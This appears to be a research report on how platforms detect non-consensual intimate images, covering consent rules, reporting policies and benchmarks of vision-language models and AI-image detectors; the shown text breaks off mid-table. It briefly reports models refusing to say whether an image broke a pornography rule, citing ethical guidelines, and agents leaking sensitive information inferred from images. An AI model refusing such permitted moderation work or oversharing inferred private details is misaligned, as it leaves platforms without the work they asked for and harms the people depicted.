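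Meta already applies a similar default. It treats a real person's face on a nude body as inherently unwanted, without asking for evidence, but it hasn't explained convincingly why it should need a report from the victim when the body is in lingerie.

The more serious objection is practical: a moderator can't apply the new signal without knowing that the image imitates a real person. The Board suggests looking at captions, comments, page titles and reports. If none of them points to a real person and the poster has disclosed the use of AI, the Board would allow Meta to conclude that the person is invented. That inference works reasonably well for celebrities, whom moderators may recognize anyway, but it is much less safe for private individuals, the people the recommendation is supposed to protect.

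Meta could reduce the harm from mistakes by removing images without punishing the accounts that posted them. According to Global Freedom of Expression, Meta originally did this with its bank of known images, removing matching posts without giving the account a strike, because it worried about penalizing people unfairly. It could do the same for impersonations where the only evidence is the presumption. A consenting poster would still lose a picture, but would not have a record as an abuser.

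### Reports from friends

The Instagram case reached the Board because of a friend, yet Meta does not treat friends' reports as evidence of non-consent. At scale, it accepts third-party reports only from sources such as the police, the media and organizations it trusts. The Board wants users to be able to designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that could report NCII for them. Some Board members would also accept reports from people the depicted person has not designated, and from people who recognize someone who has no account.

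Meta replies that it would need to verify, at scale, that a person reporting an image has authority to act for the person depicted. Without that check, people could make false claims against pictures that adults had shared willingly. Meta gave a similar answer when the Board proposed connected accounts for reports of bullying. In its June 2025 update to *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), the company called reporting on another person's behalf technically difficult and open to abuse. It prefers to expand existing tools, such as a service that lets people submit digital fingerprints of their own images for platforms to match.

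Abuse of reports could matter a great deal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 images are non-consensual.

| Whose reports the platform accepts | Non-consensual images removed | Consensual images removed | Non-consensual images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the depicted person's | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Anyone's | 25 | 19 | 25 |

In the second row, people make false or mistaken claims about only 2% of the consensual images, but those claims make 19 of the 44 removals wrong. The wider rule protects 15 more victims but also removes 18 more consensual images. Meta's reply doesn't include a figure for how often friends' reports are false, so outsiders cannot judge how realistic Meta's worry is.

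The worry applies much more to reports from strangers than to reports from connected accounts. If a user has chosen her sister as a connected account, Meta knows that the sister may report for her. Meta must still check that the picture shows the user, but it must also do so when she reports it herself, and its same-name provision suggests that it does not always require strong proof. Connected accounts might not have helped in the Instagram case, because the woman had closed her account and Meta would have needed to keep her choice on file after she left. The Integrity Institute points out that Meta has something comparable in its legacy contacts, whom users choose to look after their accounts when they die.

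British guidance gives far more weight to user reports. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer an offence, a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. For intimate images, the examples of such grounds in Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) include abusive descriptions of the person depicted, claims of revenge, and captions presenting the image as a hack or leak. A user's report suggesting that someone posted the image without consent is also enough, unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the user does not have to be the person depicted.

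Platforms can meet their duties by enforcing their own rules, but Ofcom warns that they will not comply if those rules cover less than the law does. Meta's refusal to rely on friends' reports seems hard to reconcile with this, unless it handles British reports differently. The British guidance might not have helped the woman in the Instagram video, because it depends on a report that suggests non-consent, and the two users reported the video as pornography.

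### Matching faces

A platform could avoid relying on reports by letting people register their faces and then searching uploads for matches. The Oversight Board considered and rejected an opt-in system of this kind. Such systems depend mainly on facial recognition, which raises concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias, and has disproportionately harmed marginalized communities.

The Integrity Institute shares those concerns but would still let Meta try it. A new AI-generated image has no earlier copy to match, and the victim can't know in advance what it will look like, so her face may be the only thing a system could search for. The institute would require that registration be strictly voluntary, that Meta use the data only to prevent abuse, and that independent auditors test the system for bias.

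Even a perfect match would identify the woman but not show whether she agreed to the picture. A platform could notify her and ask, which would solve the problem of images she never finds. She could also state at registration that she does not consent to any sexual AI images of herself, and a match would then be a strong signal that she had not consented. But a system that searches every upload for registered faces must also analyse everyone else's face, so the Board's concerns about surveillance extend to people who never opted in.

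### Proof of consent before publication

Adult sites increasingly require identity documents and a record of consent before they publish anything, rather than leaving an image up until someone shows that consent was missing.

Pornhub is the best-known example. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), members of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explain in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the site's main source of content before 2020 was ordinary users rather than professional producers. On 3 September 2025, the FTC (2025) and the state of Utah accused the site's operators of deceiving users about efforts to keep out CSAM and non-consensual content, and announced a proposed order.

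The order would require Aylo, Pornhub's owner, to verify that everyone in a photo or video is an adult and consented to the sexual conduct and to the production and publication of the content. According to the Utah Attorney General, Aylo must also take down content that predates the new programme until it has verified the same things for it. These requirements are much closer to the law's idea of consent than most platform rules are, because they treat filming and publication as separate permissions.

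Identity checks and signed records are far better evidence than a caption. A careful identity check can establish that a performer was over 18 on a certain date, which no one can reliably tell from a picture. A signed record can show what the performer agreed to and give investigators a name if something turns out to be wrong.

A signature looks the same whether or not somebody forced the person to sign. In the House of Lords on 16 April 2026, a speaker described the industry as "rife with coercion and trafficking" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A trafficker can make sure the paperwork is complete. Forged or borrowed papers could also get past the identity check, and how often they do depends on how carefully a site compares them with the person. A genuine record from the performers in a video does not cover someone whose face AI has added to the video.

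Records also go out of date when someone withdraws consent. Proposed amendments in the same Lords debate would have required pornography providers to verify age and consent and let performers withdraw their consent later. The speaker accepted a statutory review with a fixed timetable instead. According to VerifyMy, a company that sells verification services, the final legislation did not give performers the right to withdraw consent for material already published. A site may voluntarily remove material when a performer withdraws consent, but a valid record from five years ago does not show whether the performer still consents.

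OpenAI's Sora, an AI video generator, offered one way to make a consent record revocable. According to the Integrity Institute, people had to record themselves and opt in before anyone could use their likeness. They could also choose who could use it and later revoke that access. The institute approves of the principle but notes that gaps in enforcement appeared soon after launch. Revoking access also cannot recall videos that other people have already downloaded.

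Most of the evidence about compliance comes from interested parties. Aylo told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the material at issue dated from before 2020, that it had since added uploader verification, proof of consent and identity checks, and that the settlement made no substantive changes to practices already in place or in progress. 404 Media likewise notes that the complaint focuses largely on content from before 2020. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Pornhub to pay $5 million, implement new safeguards in child-exploitation case*, the complaint alleges that Aylo did not begin even limited audits until 2020, after pressure from card processors and damaging press coverage. The proposed order provides for an independent audit every two years for ten years, which should eventually produce better evidence than either side's statements.

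Consent records can also endanger the people they are meant to protect. The same complaint alleges that Aylo collected performers' identity documents and Social Security numbers and promised to keep them secure, but stored them without encryption or other basic protections. A leak could expose a performer's legal name to anyone who had seen her videos.

That risk makes it hard to extend the method to Instagram or X, where a couple would have to upload their passports before posting a beach photo. The Integrity Institute proposes asking for proof only after a report alleges that an image shows a real person without consent. The platform would presume non-consent unless the poster proved otherwise. This is easy enough for someone who posted her own picture and can confirm her identity. If she posted a picture of her partner, she would need the partner's confirmation, and the platform would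 have to judge whether the partner gave it freely.

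## How well vision-language models read the context

Few platforms could demand proof of consent for every picture, so most have to judge consent from the picture's context. Researchers have begun to measure how well vision-language models do this. Most of their tests measure a proxy for consent, because the researchers did not know what the people pictured had agreed to.

### Screening Grok's conversations

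The Delft University of Technology study *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* tested a vision-language model on the kind of material an X moderator would face. Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X restricted the tool that produced January's flood of images. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve them for 50,041.

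They gave Qwen3.5, an open VLM, each of these conversations, including the user's request, any earlier post and the available images. The model judged whether the user had explicitly asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It answered yes to both for 2,643 conversations. A human annotator then checked all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,041.

The model's flags were right 58% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the conversations that the annotator had not confirmed, but there were so many of these conversations that the 1,117 wrong flags made up 42% of all its flags.

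The three researchers estimated what the model had missed by independently labelling 200 conversations, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and treating the majority label as correct. The model's recall was 0.985 for the requests and 0.983 for Grok's compliance.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance, because half of the sample came from the 5% of conversations that it had flagged. If the sample contained about 60 true cases, a recall of 0.98 means the model missed one. At one miss per 100 passed conversations, it would have missed about 470 cases among the 47,398 conversations it passed, and its recall over the whole collection would be about 76%. One miss is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the real number could be close to zero or well over a thousand. The sample is too small to support the researchers' inference from the low miss rate that they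 overlooked few cases.

The researchers did not always agree. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people beyond chance and equals 1 when they always agree, was 0.725 for the requests and 0.736 for compliance. Sometimes an image from the earlier post was missing, or there was too little conversation to judge from. Sometimes they could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, or whether the pictures before and after the edit showed the same person. They also disagreed about whether an image was intimate and whether an edit had made it more intimate.

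Models run into the same three problems, which have different remedies. If a fact is missing, more information helps. If a model misses evidence that is there but hard to see, a better model helps. If people disagree about what the rule means, someone has to decide which meaning applies.

Information about consent was missing throughout, and the researchers did not ask Qwen3.5 about it. Instead, they relied on the annotator's count of users who wrote as the person in the picture (57) or about somebody else (1,469). Leaving out the 57 lowers the estimated share of abusive conversations only from 3.05% to 2.94%. The ambiguity therefore has little effect on the prevalence estimate, but it matters a great deal in any single case because the researchers could not verify who was behind an account.

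Qwen3.5 also described the people users had targeted. In samples the researchers checked, it counted them correctly 96% of the time and was right about their perceived gender 99.5% of the time. It was right about their public role, such as celebrity, politician, content creator or private individual, only 52% of the time. Two human annotators also agreed poorly on this (kappa 0.441), often disagreeing over whether someone was a private individual or a creator. A picture doesn't show whether a woman is well known, and the model could not search the web.

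Public role matters to moderators because some consent signals, such as press reports, rarely exist for private people. The researchers estimate that 22.7% of targets are private individuals. They call this conservative because the model may have put some private people in other categories, but it could equally have labeled people from those categories as private.

The study supports showing a model the whole conversation, because some requests combine words and pictures that look harmless separately but have a sexual purpose together. An account's history would also help, though Qwen3.5 judged each conversation separately. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 had more than one case. These users accounted for 56% of all confirmed cases, and nine accounts produced a fifth of them.

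### Giving the model a written policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared VLMs with the social network Bluesky's own moderation system. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organizations. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements.

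The nine harm labels are porn, sexual, figurative (sexual cartoons and art), nudity, graphic media, self-harm, intolerance, rude and threat. None concerns consent. Bluesky's community guidelines, which the researchers included in some prompts, ban non-consensual content, but the only label available for it was a catch-all, "other-unsafe". If a man posted an explicit photo of his ex-girlfriend without her consent, a model that labeled it porn would be scored as correct. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can apply a platform's rules on sexual content, but not whether they can judge consent.

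Bluesky applies six of the nine labels automatically, by setting fixed thresholds on scores from Hive's classifiers. The comparison is therefore largely between a VLM that reads a policy and a classifier that scores pixels. These are the results on the random posts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
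| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, given Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own rules | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Bluesky's system made no wrong flags but missed almost nine in ten violations (recall 0.12). Gemini found two-thirds of them (recall 0.67), but 45% of its flags were wrong. The annotators found only 27 violations among the 1,000 random posts, so a single post changes recall by about four points. Small differences in recall between the models therefore mean little, but the gap between Bluesky's system and Gemini is too wide to explain by the small number of violations.

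Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Among the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, 35% were violations, and Gemini's precision rose to 0.80 with a recall of 0.87. Bluesky's system scored zero on this group only because the researchers had built the group from posts that the system had missed or passed.

Majumdar and colleagues first gave the models only short definitions of the labels, then added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts, or both. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Showing Gemini examples of past decisions instead of the rules worked about as well, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost nearly three times as much.

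Llama Guard 4, a safety model that Meta trained to check chatbot prompts and answers against a fixed list of harms, scored well below Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model on which it is based. Using its own rules, it flagged 15% of the posts from verified organizations, all of which the annotators considered harmless. Using Bluesky's policy reduced that to about 4%, but it still scored below Scout. Training on one set of rules seems to have made the model worse at following another. On the random posts, Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept new policies, caught 96% of violations but flagged 34% of all posts.

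Both the models and the annotators judged each post without seeing its thread or the pages it linked to. This hardly matters for most nudity, but for NCII the replies may contain the only evidence, such as a friend of the woman asking the poster to take the picture down.

### When the facts are missing

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs notice when a fact needed for a moderation decision is missing. They broke down published rules from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into small conditions and assembled 2,166 cases, each with an image and some text. Of these, 666 concern nudity or sexualized content, and in 360 of those the right answer is that nobody can decide yet, because an unknown fact could change the outcome.

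The models classified each case as decidable or not. Lu and colleagues scored them by F1 averaged over the two possible answers, on a scale to 100. Human experts scored 88.9 on a subset of the cases. The best model, a small open one called Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 64.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.6, GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 and Gemini 3.1 scored 38.6. Models with greater general ability did not score higher on this task, though all of the models tested have successors that may do better.

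Giving the models the rules already broken into conditions changed little. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 lost 3.8. This conflicts with ModerationBench less than it may seem to, because detailed rules can help a model choose a label for what it sees without helping it detect missing information.

Lu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may decide when they should hold back. On cases that can't be decided from the text, the image or both together, GPT-5.4 was right only 10.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 7.4%. But the same models scored just 16.2% and 8.2% on cases where the text and the image were each enough to decide, so they look inconsistent rather than simply overconfident.

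The missing facts in these cases were the audience and the purpose, such as whether a nude image was for medical teaching. Consent was not tested. The researchers supplied the missing fact, varied it, and checked whether the model's verdict on the same image changed when it should. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.1 on individual verdicts, but no model got every version of a case right more than 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the experts. If models treat consent in the same way, a platform that attached a consent record to an image could not rely on a VLM to apply it consistently. The platform could instead use ordinary software to enforce a rule such as "remove the image if the depicted person has refused".

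### Reading consent from words

The Reddit study *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* directly tested whether models could judge consent, using only the text of posts. A search of five sexual subreddits for telltale words found 3,718 posts. Three annotators read them, and at least two judged 298 to be non-consensual.

GPT-4, now an old model, received instructions but no examples. It found 95% of the non-consensual posts in the test set, but only 52% of its flags were right. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on part of the labelled data, found 98% of them, and 76% of its flags were right. The GPT-4 figures are best read as approximate, because the study also reports an accuracy of 75%, while the 95% and 52% figures would imply more than 90%, given the share of posts that were non-consensual.

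When the researchers checked 500 posts from ten other subreddits, RoBERTa's recall fell to 60%, while a version they had trained by a different method reached 89%. They recommend using such a classifier to help human moderators, who would make the final decision.

High recall here means that the model finds posts that sound non-consensual to a reader. The labelled set included only posts with telltale words, and nobody asked the people in the pictures whether they had consented. If a man posts his ex-girlfriend's photo without her consent under the caption "good morning", the test doesn't count it as a miss because such posts aren't in the labelled set. The study is good evidence that software can catch posters whose words reveal a lack of consent, but it doesn't measure how many people who post non-consensual images reveal this in their words.

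### What models fail to see

VLMs sometimes overlook or misread the evidence they are given. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *VMODA* that VLMs tend to describe a picture as a whole and miss small details that decide the case, and often misunderstand innuendo. Their system enlarges parts of the image and makes the model describe the objects, the scene and the implied meaning before it compares the descriptions with the rules. They report accuracy gains of up to 54.3% over existing tools.

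Bao and colleagues also found that some models would not answer when asked whether an image broke a rule against pornography. One cited its ethical guidelines instead of giving a yes or no. A platform has to decide in advance how to handle these refusals. Treating them as passes could let the most explicit pictures through, while treating them as violations will remove lawful ones.

A model may also recognize every detail in an image but miss what the details reveal together. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) tested this with 6,700 images that its researchers graded for privacy risk, on the principle that details that are harmless alone can be damaging together. The strongest models graded severity well when they had structured guidance, but consistently underestimated the risk from combinations of details. They could easily make the same mistake with intimate images, where a tattoo and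 the wallpaper behind a woman may identify her to people who know her even if her face is out of frame.

*Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) had found that models remained poor at recognizing privacy risks, even with a framework to guide them. The more positive later result may reflect better models, but the two studies used different frameworks, so it is hard to say how much models have improved.

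A model that interprets images more accurately will not necessarily handle the information more appropriately. *MPCI-Bench*, which tests AI agents using contextual integrity, found that agents often shared too much in order to be useful, and that they disproportionately leaked sensitive information they had inferred from images. The agents had interpreted the images well enough to infer this information, but passed it on to people who should not have had it.

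### Disagreement about the rule

In ModerationBench, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually gave the same label. When they differed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy, and many of the disagreements were over whether a post was "porn" or merely "sexual" or "figurative". Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their own agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.27), and they agreed least about rudeness. They had a clearer preference when the labels were "sexual" and "porn", favoring Gemma's answer in 89% of cases.

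A more capable model would not necessarily resolve the remaining disputes, because the policy can be read in more than one way. Bluesky could resolve them by rewriting the policy. Until it does, a model's score depends partly on which researchers labeled the data.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) proposes scoring models separately on cases where annotators agree and cases where they legitimately differ. With one combined score, a model can lose marks for siding with a reasonable minority, and readers can't tell this from an obvious mistake. For intimate imagery, the disputed cases might include an AI edit that removes a woman's hijab, which some annotators would call intimate and others would not.

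People also disagree about what counts as consent, and models seem to have learned one side's view. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested eight language models on written scenarios in which a person agrees to something because of a lie. An "essential" lie is about the nature of what the person agrees to, while a "material" lie is about something else that matters to their decision. Ordinary people see more consent after a material lie than after an essential one, even though they think the material lie matters more to the victim. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern.

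This is encouraging in one way because it suggests that models with the facts can reason about consent much as people do. But according to the study, the popular view contradicts legal doctrine. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires authorization free from fraud and misrepresentation, so a model that relied on common intuition might find consent where there is none under the Act. A platform that wants to apply the legal standard should write it into the prompt and test whether the model follows it.

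### Why test data are scarce

Testing whether a model can judge consent requires images whose consent status is known, and usually only the people involved know it. Bao and colleagues point out that legal restrictions make sexual images hard to collect, and that standards differ between regions. Labelling can also harm the people who do it. The Delft researchers had just one person check the 2,643 flagged conversations, accepting less reliable labels so that fewer people would have to see the material.

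Platforms hold the best data and may refuse to share it. X rejected the Delft team's request for access under the Digital Services Act, so the team collected public conversations through ten accounts it had created for the purpose. The team acknowledges that this probably broke X's rules.

Many researchers get their images from the open web. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a model that follows a written safety policy. They took most of its training images from LAION-400M, a huge collection crawled from the web. The resulting dataset's ten categories include sexual content but not consent. The researchers kept a harmful image only if four VLMs agreed on its category, and the images this filter discards are probably the ones that moderators find hardest. They assembled a smaller set by hand to make up for such weaknesses, and 2,213 of its 2,863 images are AI-generated.

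Images from the web can themselves be abusive. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined ImageNet, which researchers have used for years to train and compare vision models. They found pornographic pictures in it, including upskirt photographs.

Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues, in *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, reviewed 153 computer science papers that used real nude images, typically to build or test nudity detectors. They found none that discussed whether the people in the images had consented. More than half of the papers printed nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces visible. Almost two-thirds created new datasets, and a fifth of those did not name a source. Five papers made their datasets public. Some researchers had deliberately collected abusive material, and one paper used images it described as coming from "hidden or self cameras".

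Much of this research was meant to help keep unwanted or abusive images off platforms. Yet when a person's picture appears in such a paper, it is published without permission again, in an archive built to be permanent. Cintaqia and colleagues argue that collecting the images is non-consensual even if the person posted them willingly, because she did not know of this use. This follows from treating consent as specific to each use.

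One objection is that a nudity detector has to learn from pictures of nudity, and that victims benefit from good detectors. Cintaqia and colleagues accept that some tasks may need such data, and they propose a data trust. People would contribute nude and sexual images for research, with ongoing, informed consent, and would help govern the collection. This would suit nudity detection well, though the contributors might not resemble the people whom platforms most often misjudge.

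A data trust would be much less useful for training a model to recognize missing consent, because every image in it would be consensual. A model trained to separate those images from abusive ones found elsewhere might only learn to distinguish the cameras used to take them.

A better test would keep the picture the same and change the facts around it, as Lu and colleagues did with audience and purpose. Researchers could show a model one volunteer's photo with a caption in her own name, then with a caption from an ex-partner, then with a note that she has withdrawn her permission. They would know the right answer each time because they had written the facts, and they would not need images of victims.

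## Whether an image is synthetic, and whether it shows a real person

When a platform learns that AI made an intimate image, it still has to find out whether the image shows an identifiable person and whether that person agreed to it. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the way an image was made and the consent of the person in it vary independently. All four combinations occur:

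| | The depicted person agreed | The depicted person did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A woman makes a nude self-portrait with AI and posts it | A stranger nudifies her holiday photo |
| Authentic | A performer publishes a video of herself | An ex-partner publishes a private photo |

Even a perfect detector of AI images could only distinguish the table's rows, not determine whether the person shown consented. A platform that removed every synthetic nude would delete the self-portrait and leave up the ex-partner's photo. The table leaves out AI images of invented people because they show no real person whose consent could be missing.

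The rows can also be hard to separate, because people use AI to retouch photographs as well as to invent scenes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-image detectors, counts AI enhancement as AI involvement, but not ordinary cropping or compression. By that definition, a private photo that an ex-partner sharpened with AI is an AI image, even though the woman in it really posed for it. A moderator who took a detector's "AI" label to mean "fake" would misjudge this photo.

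### How detectors recognize AI images

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. This process leaves statistical traces, for instance in the pattern of fine and coarse detail, and some detectors learn to recognize them.

Other detectors measure reconstruction error. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a program called a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The decoder belongs to an autoencoder, a pair of programs that compress an image and then rebuild it. An image that came out of the decoder barely changes if someone compresses and rebuilds it again, while a photograph usually changes more. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, scores an image *v* like this:

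*s*(*v*) = −log(1 − cos(φ(*v*), φ(*R*(*v*))))

*R*(*v*) is the rebuilt copy, φ is a large vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two such lists are, with a maximum of 1. With natural logarithms, a similarity of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6 and a similarity of 0.90 gives 2.3. A higher score means the image is more likely to be AI-generated.

The method depends heavily on having the right decoder. In one of Pandey's tests, it detected 94 to 100% of the images from four generators when it used each generator's exact decoder, at a false positive rate of 5%. With nearly identical versions of those decoders, it detected only 7 to 42%. A platform receives images from generators it cannot identify in advance, so it will often have the wrong decoder.

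A third approach trains a small classifier on the numbers that a large vision model produces. Pandey trained one on 5,000 photographs, using rebuilt copies as stand-ins for AI images, and it detected 87.5% of the AI images in a standard benchmark at the same false positive rate. It did at least as well as a classifier trained on 162,000 real AI images. But detection fell by 19 to 27 points when an image was blurred slightly, or resized once and saved again as a JPEG, as social platforms routinely do. Another detector that relied more on an image's content lost at most 8 points.

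Platforms can also ask a VLM whether an image is real. A VLM can use world knowledge as well as any flaws in the picture, which helps when the image shows a famous person or a news event.

### Watermarks and signed records

An image generator can make its output easier to identify as synthetic by adding a watermark or a provenance record. A watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the pixels that people cannot see but matching software can detect, ideally even after cropping or filtering. A provenance record is metadata that describes the file's history. Under the C2PA industry standard, software that creates or edits an image records what it did and adds a digital signature tied to the pixels, so anyone can check whether the image has changed since.

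*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested C2PA and SynthID checks on images that people had shared on X in the week after OpenAI launched its GPT-Image-2 generator. None of the images still had a C2PA record, because X strips metadata from uploads. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID watermark in 36 of 200 images. All 36 were posted from 25 April 2026 onwards, when OpenAI was apparently introducing the watermark, and they made up 65% of the 55 images from those days. The checker found no watermark in 200 ordinary photographs.

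A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI made an image, but a missing one is very weak evidence that the image is authentic. A watermark exists only if the generator adds one, and people who run an open-source model themselves can decide whether it does. A missing watermark is especially weak evidence when the image may have been nudified. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied sexual AI images and videos of real people on the anonymous forum 4chan and found that open-source models dominated their production.

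A valid record also does not establish consent. If a camera signed the ex-partner's private photo, the signature would prove that the photo was authentic and unedited, which might make its publication worse for the woman in it.

### Accuracy on images from the open web

Detectors do much worse on images that have circulated online than on standard test sets. Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that news outlets, fact-checkers or the images' creators had documented, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems and reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

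| System | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| VLMs specialized in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose VLMs (average of 8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system | 60% | 2% | 79% |

One visual detector averaged 95% on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% on this one. Yu and colleagues ran the general-purpose models with little or no extended reasoning, and developers have released stronger models since, so a score above 79% is probably achievable today.

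The general-purpose models also relied on evidence outside the picture. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, these models' detection rate for the affected AI images fell by 13 percentage points. It fell by 45 points for the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text about the claimed event. One model correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Models have no comparable information about an ordinary woman's bedroom, so the advantage of general-purpose models may well be smaller for intimate images.

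Nudification often changes only part of a photograph, and partial edits are especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 pairs of images, each consisting of an AI edit and its original. For 17 of these pairs, most of the systems classified both versions as real.

The 4chan study gives more direct evidence. Cui and colleagues ran sexual images from the forum through a commercial detector from Hive, separate from the moderation classifier described earlier, and it identified 13,539 as AI-generated. They then trained a second detector on pairs of original and nudified photos, and it found 2,363 nudified images among those Hive's detector had judged real. If all of these detections are correct, Hive's detector missed at least 15% of the nudified images. But Cui and colleagues validated the second detector on only 42 images. Although it classified all 42 correctly, its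 true error rate could still be about 7%.

Detectors also become outdated as generators improve. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X posts that users had flagged as misleading. Half the images were AI-generated and half were real photographs with false captions. The systems scored between 58 and 70%, and wrongly flagged 15 to 31% of the photographs. Recall fell from 75% on images from early 2023 to 39% on images from late 2025 for one specialized detector, and from 82 to 62% for the VLM Gemma 3. Some apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, because the labeling was mostly automatic. When Chrysidis and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the labels for AI images.

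Keeping a detector up to date seems to help a lot. In Ali's test, Hive's detector caught 84% of the GPT-Image-2 images and wrongly flagged none of 200 photographs. It often identified the correct generator, which suggests that Hive had already trained it on GPT-Image-2 images. Three open detectors that predated GPT-Image-2 did worse overall. One caught 85% of the AI images but wrongly flagged 17% of the photographs, while another flagged almost no photographs but caught only 7.5% of the AI images. The photographs came from Flickr and dated from 2014 or earlier, so they may have been easier to tell apart from AI images than recent phone pictures.

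Test sets can also contain accidental clues about which images are synthetic. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* reports that a detector a social platform put into use in 2026 was 86% accurate on a benchmark called Chameleon. Pandey found that every real image in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 AI images is, so a classifier that checked only width would score almost perfectly. The platform's detector was not trained on Chameleon and probably did not learn to use width, but scores on the benchmark are hard to trust. The platform used the detector to show some users fewer posts from accounts full of AI content, where a wrong flag does much less damage than in a case of suspected abuse.

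### Whether anyone could recognize the person

For a synthetic image, a platform also has to decide whether the woman in it is real. According to *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026), the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers such an image only if it shows certain parts of the body and the person is identifiable by her face, her likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a tattoo. A moderator may not recognize a woman whom her classmates would recognize immediately.

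Software can recognize famous people fairly well. Cui and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each image showed a celebrity, then added a second step to check the answer because the model alone often mistook ordinary people for celebrities. The combined system correctly classified 88% of 100 hand-labelled images. It classified 55.8% of the AI images and videos on 4chan as showing people who were not celebrities, even though the researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

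They compare this with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that abusers have shifted towards ordinary people. Part of the difference must come from the choice of site, since a major site in the earlier research accepted only celebrity targets. A real shift is still plausible. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how early face-swapping tools took considerable skill, whereas an abuser can now nudify someone from a single photo within minutes.

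Celebrity recognition doesn't help identify these private targets, and searching for names has the same weakness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined AI models built to imitate particular people, and judged whether a target was identifiable by reading the model's title and searching for the name on Google. A picture of a private woman may come without a name, and even with one, a search might find little.

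Without a name or a reference photo, a model cannot reliably distinguish a private woman's face from an invented one. As noted earlier, this limits the Oversight Board's proposed presumption about AI impersonations.

### Comparing faces before and after an edit

The operator of an image-editing tool often has the reference photo that a social platform lacks, because the user uploaded it. AI Forensics proposed a check that uses this advantage after examining apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. The group's *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of nine leading image-editing models there undressed a person in an AI-generated picture when prompted. The group also ran its own editing apps to see what people would request. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, overwhelmingly aimed at women, and up to 4.5% targeted children.

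Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe the check, which uses freely available software:

1. Compare the face in the uploaded picture with the face in the edited one, and compute a similarity score.
2. Score the edited picture for sexual content, either by detecting exposed body parts or with a classifier that considers the whole image.
3. Flag the edit if both scores are above their thresholds.

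The check doesn't require anyone to know the woman's name, and it avoids a database of registered faces. It would treat four requests as follows, assuming that the software scores each one correctly:

| Request | Same face before and after | Sexual result | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
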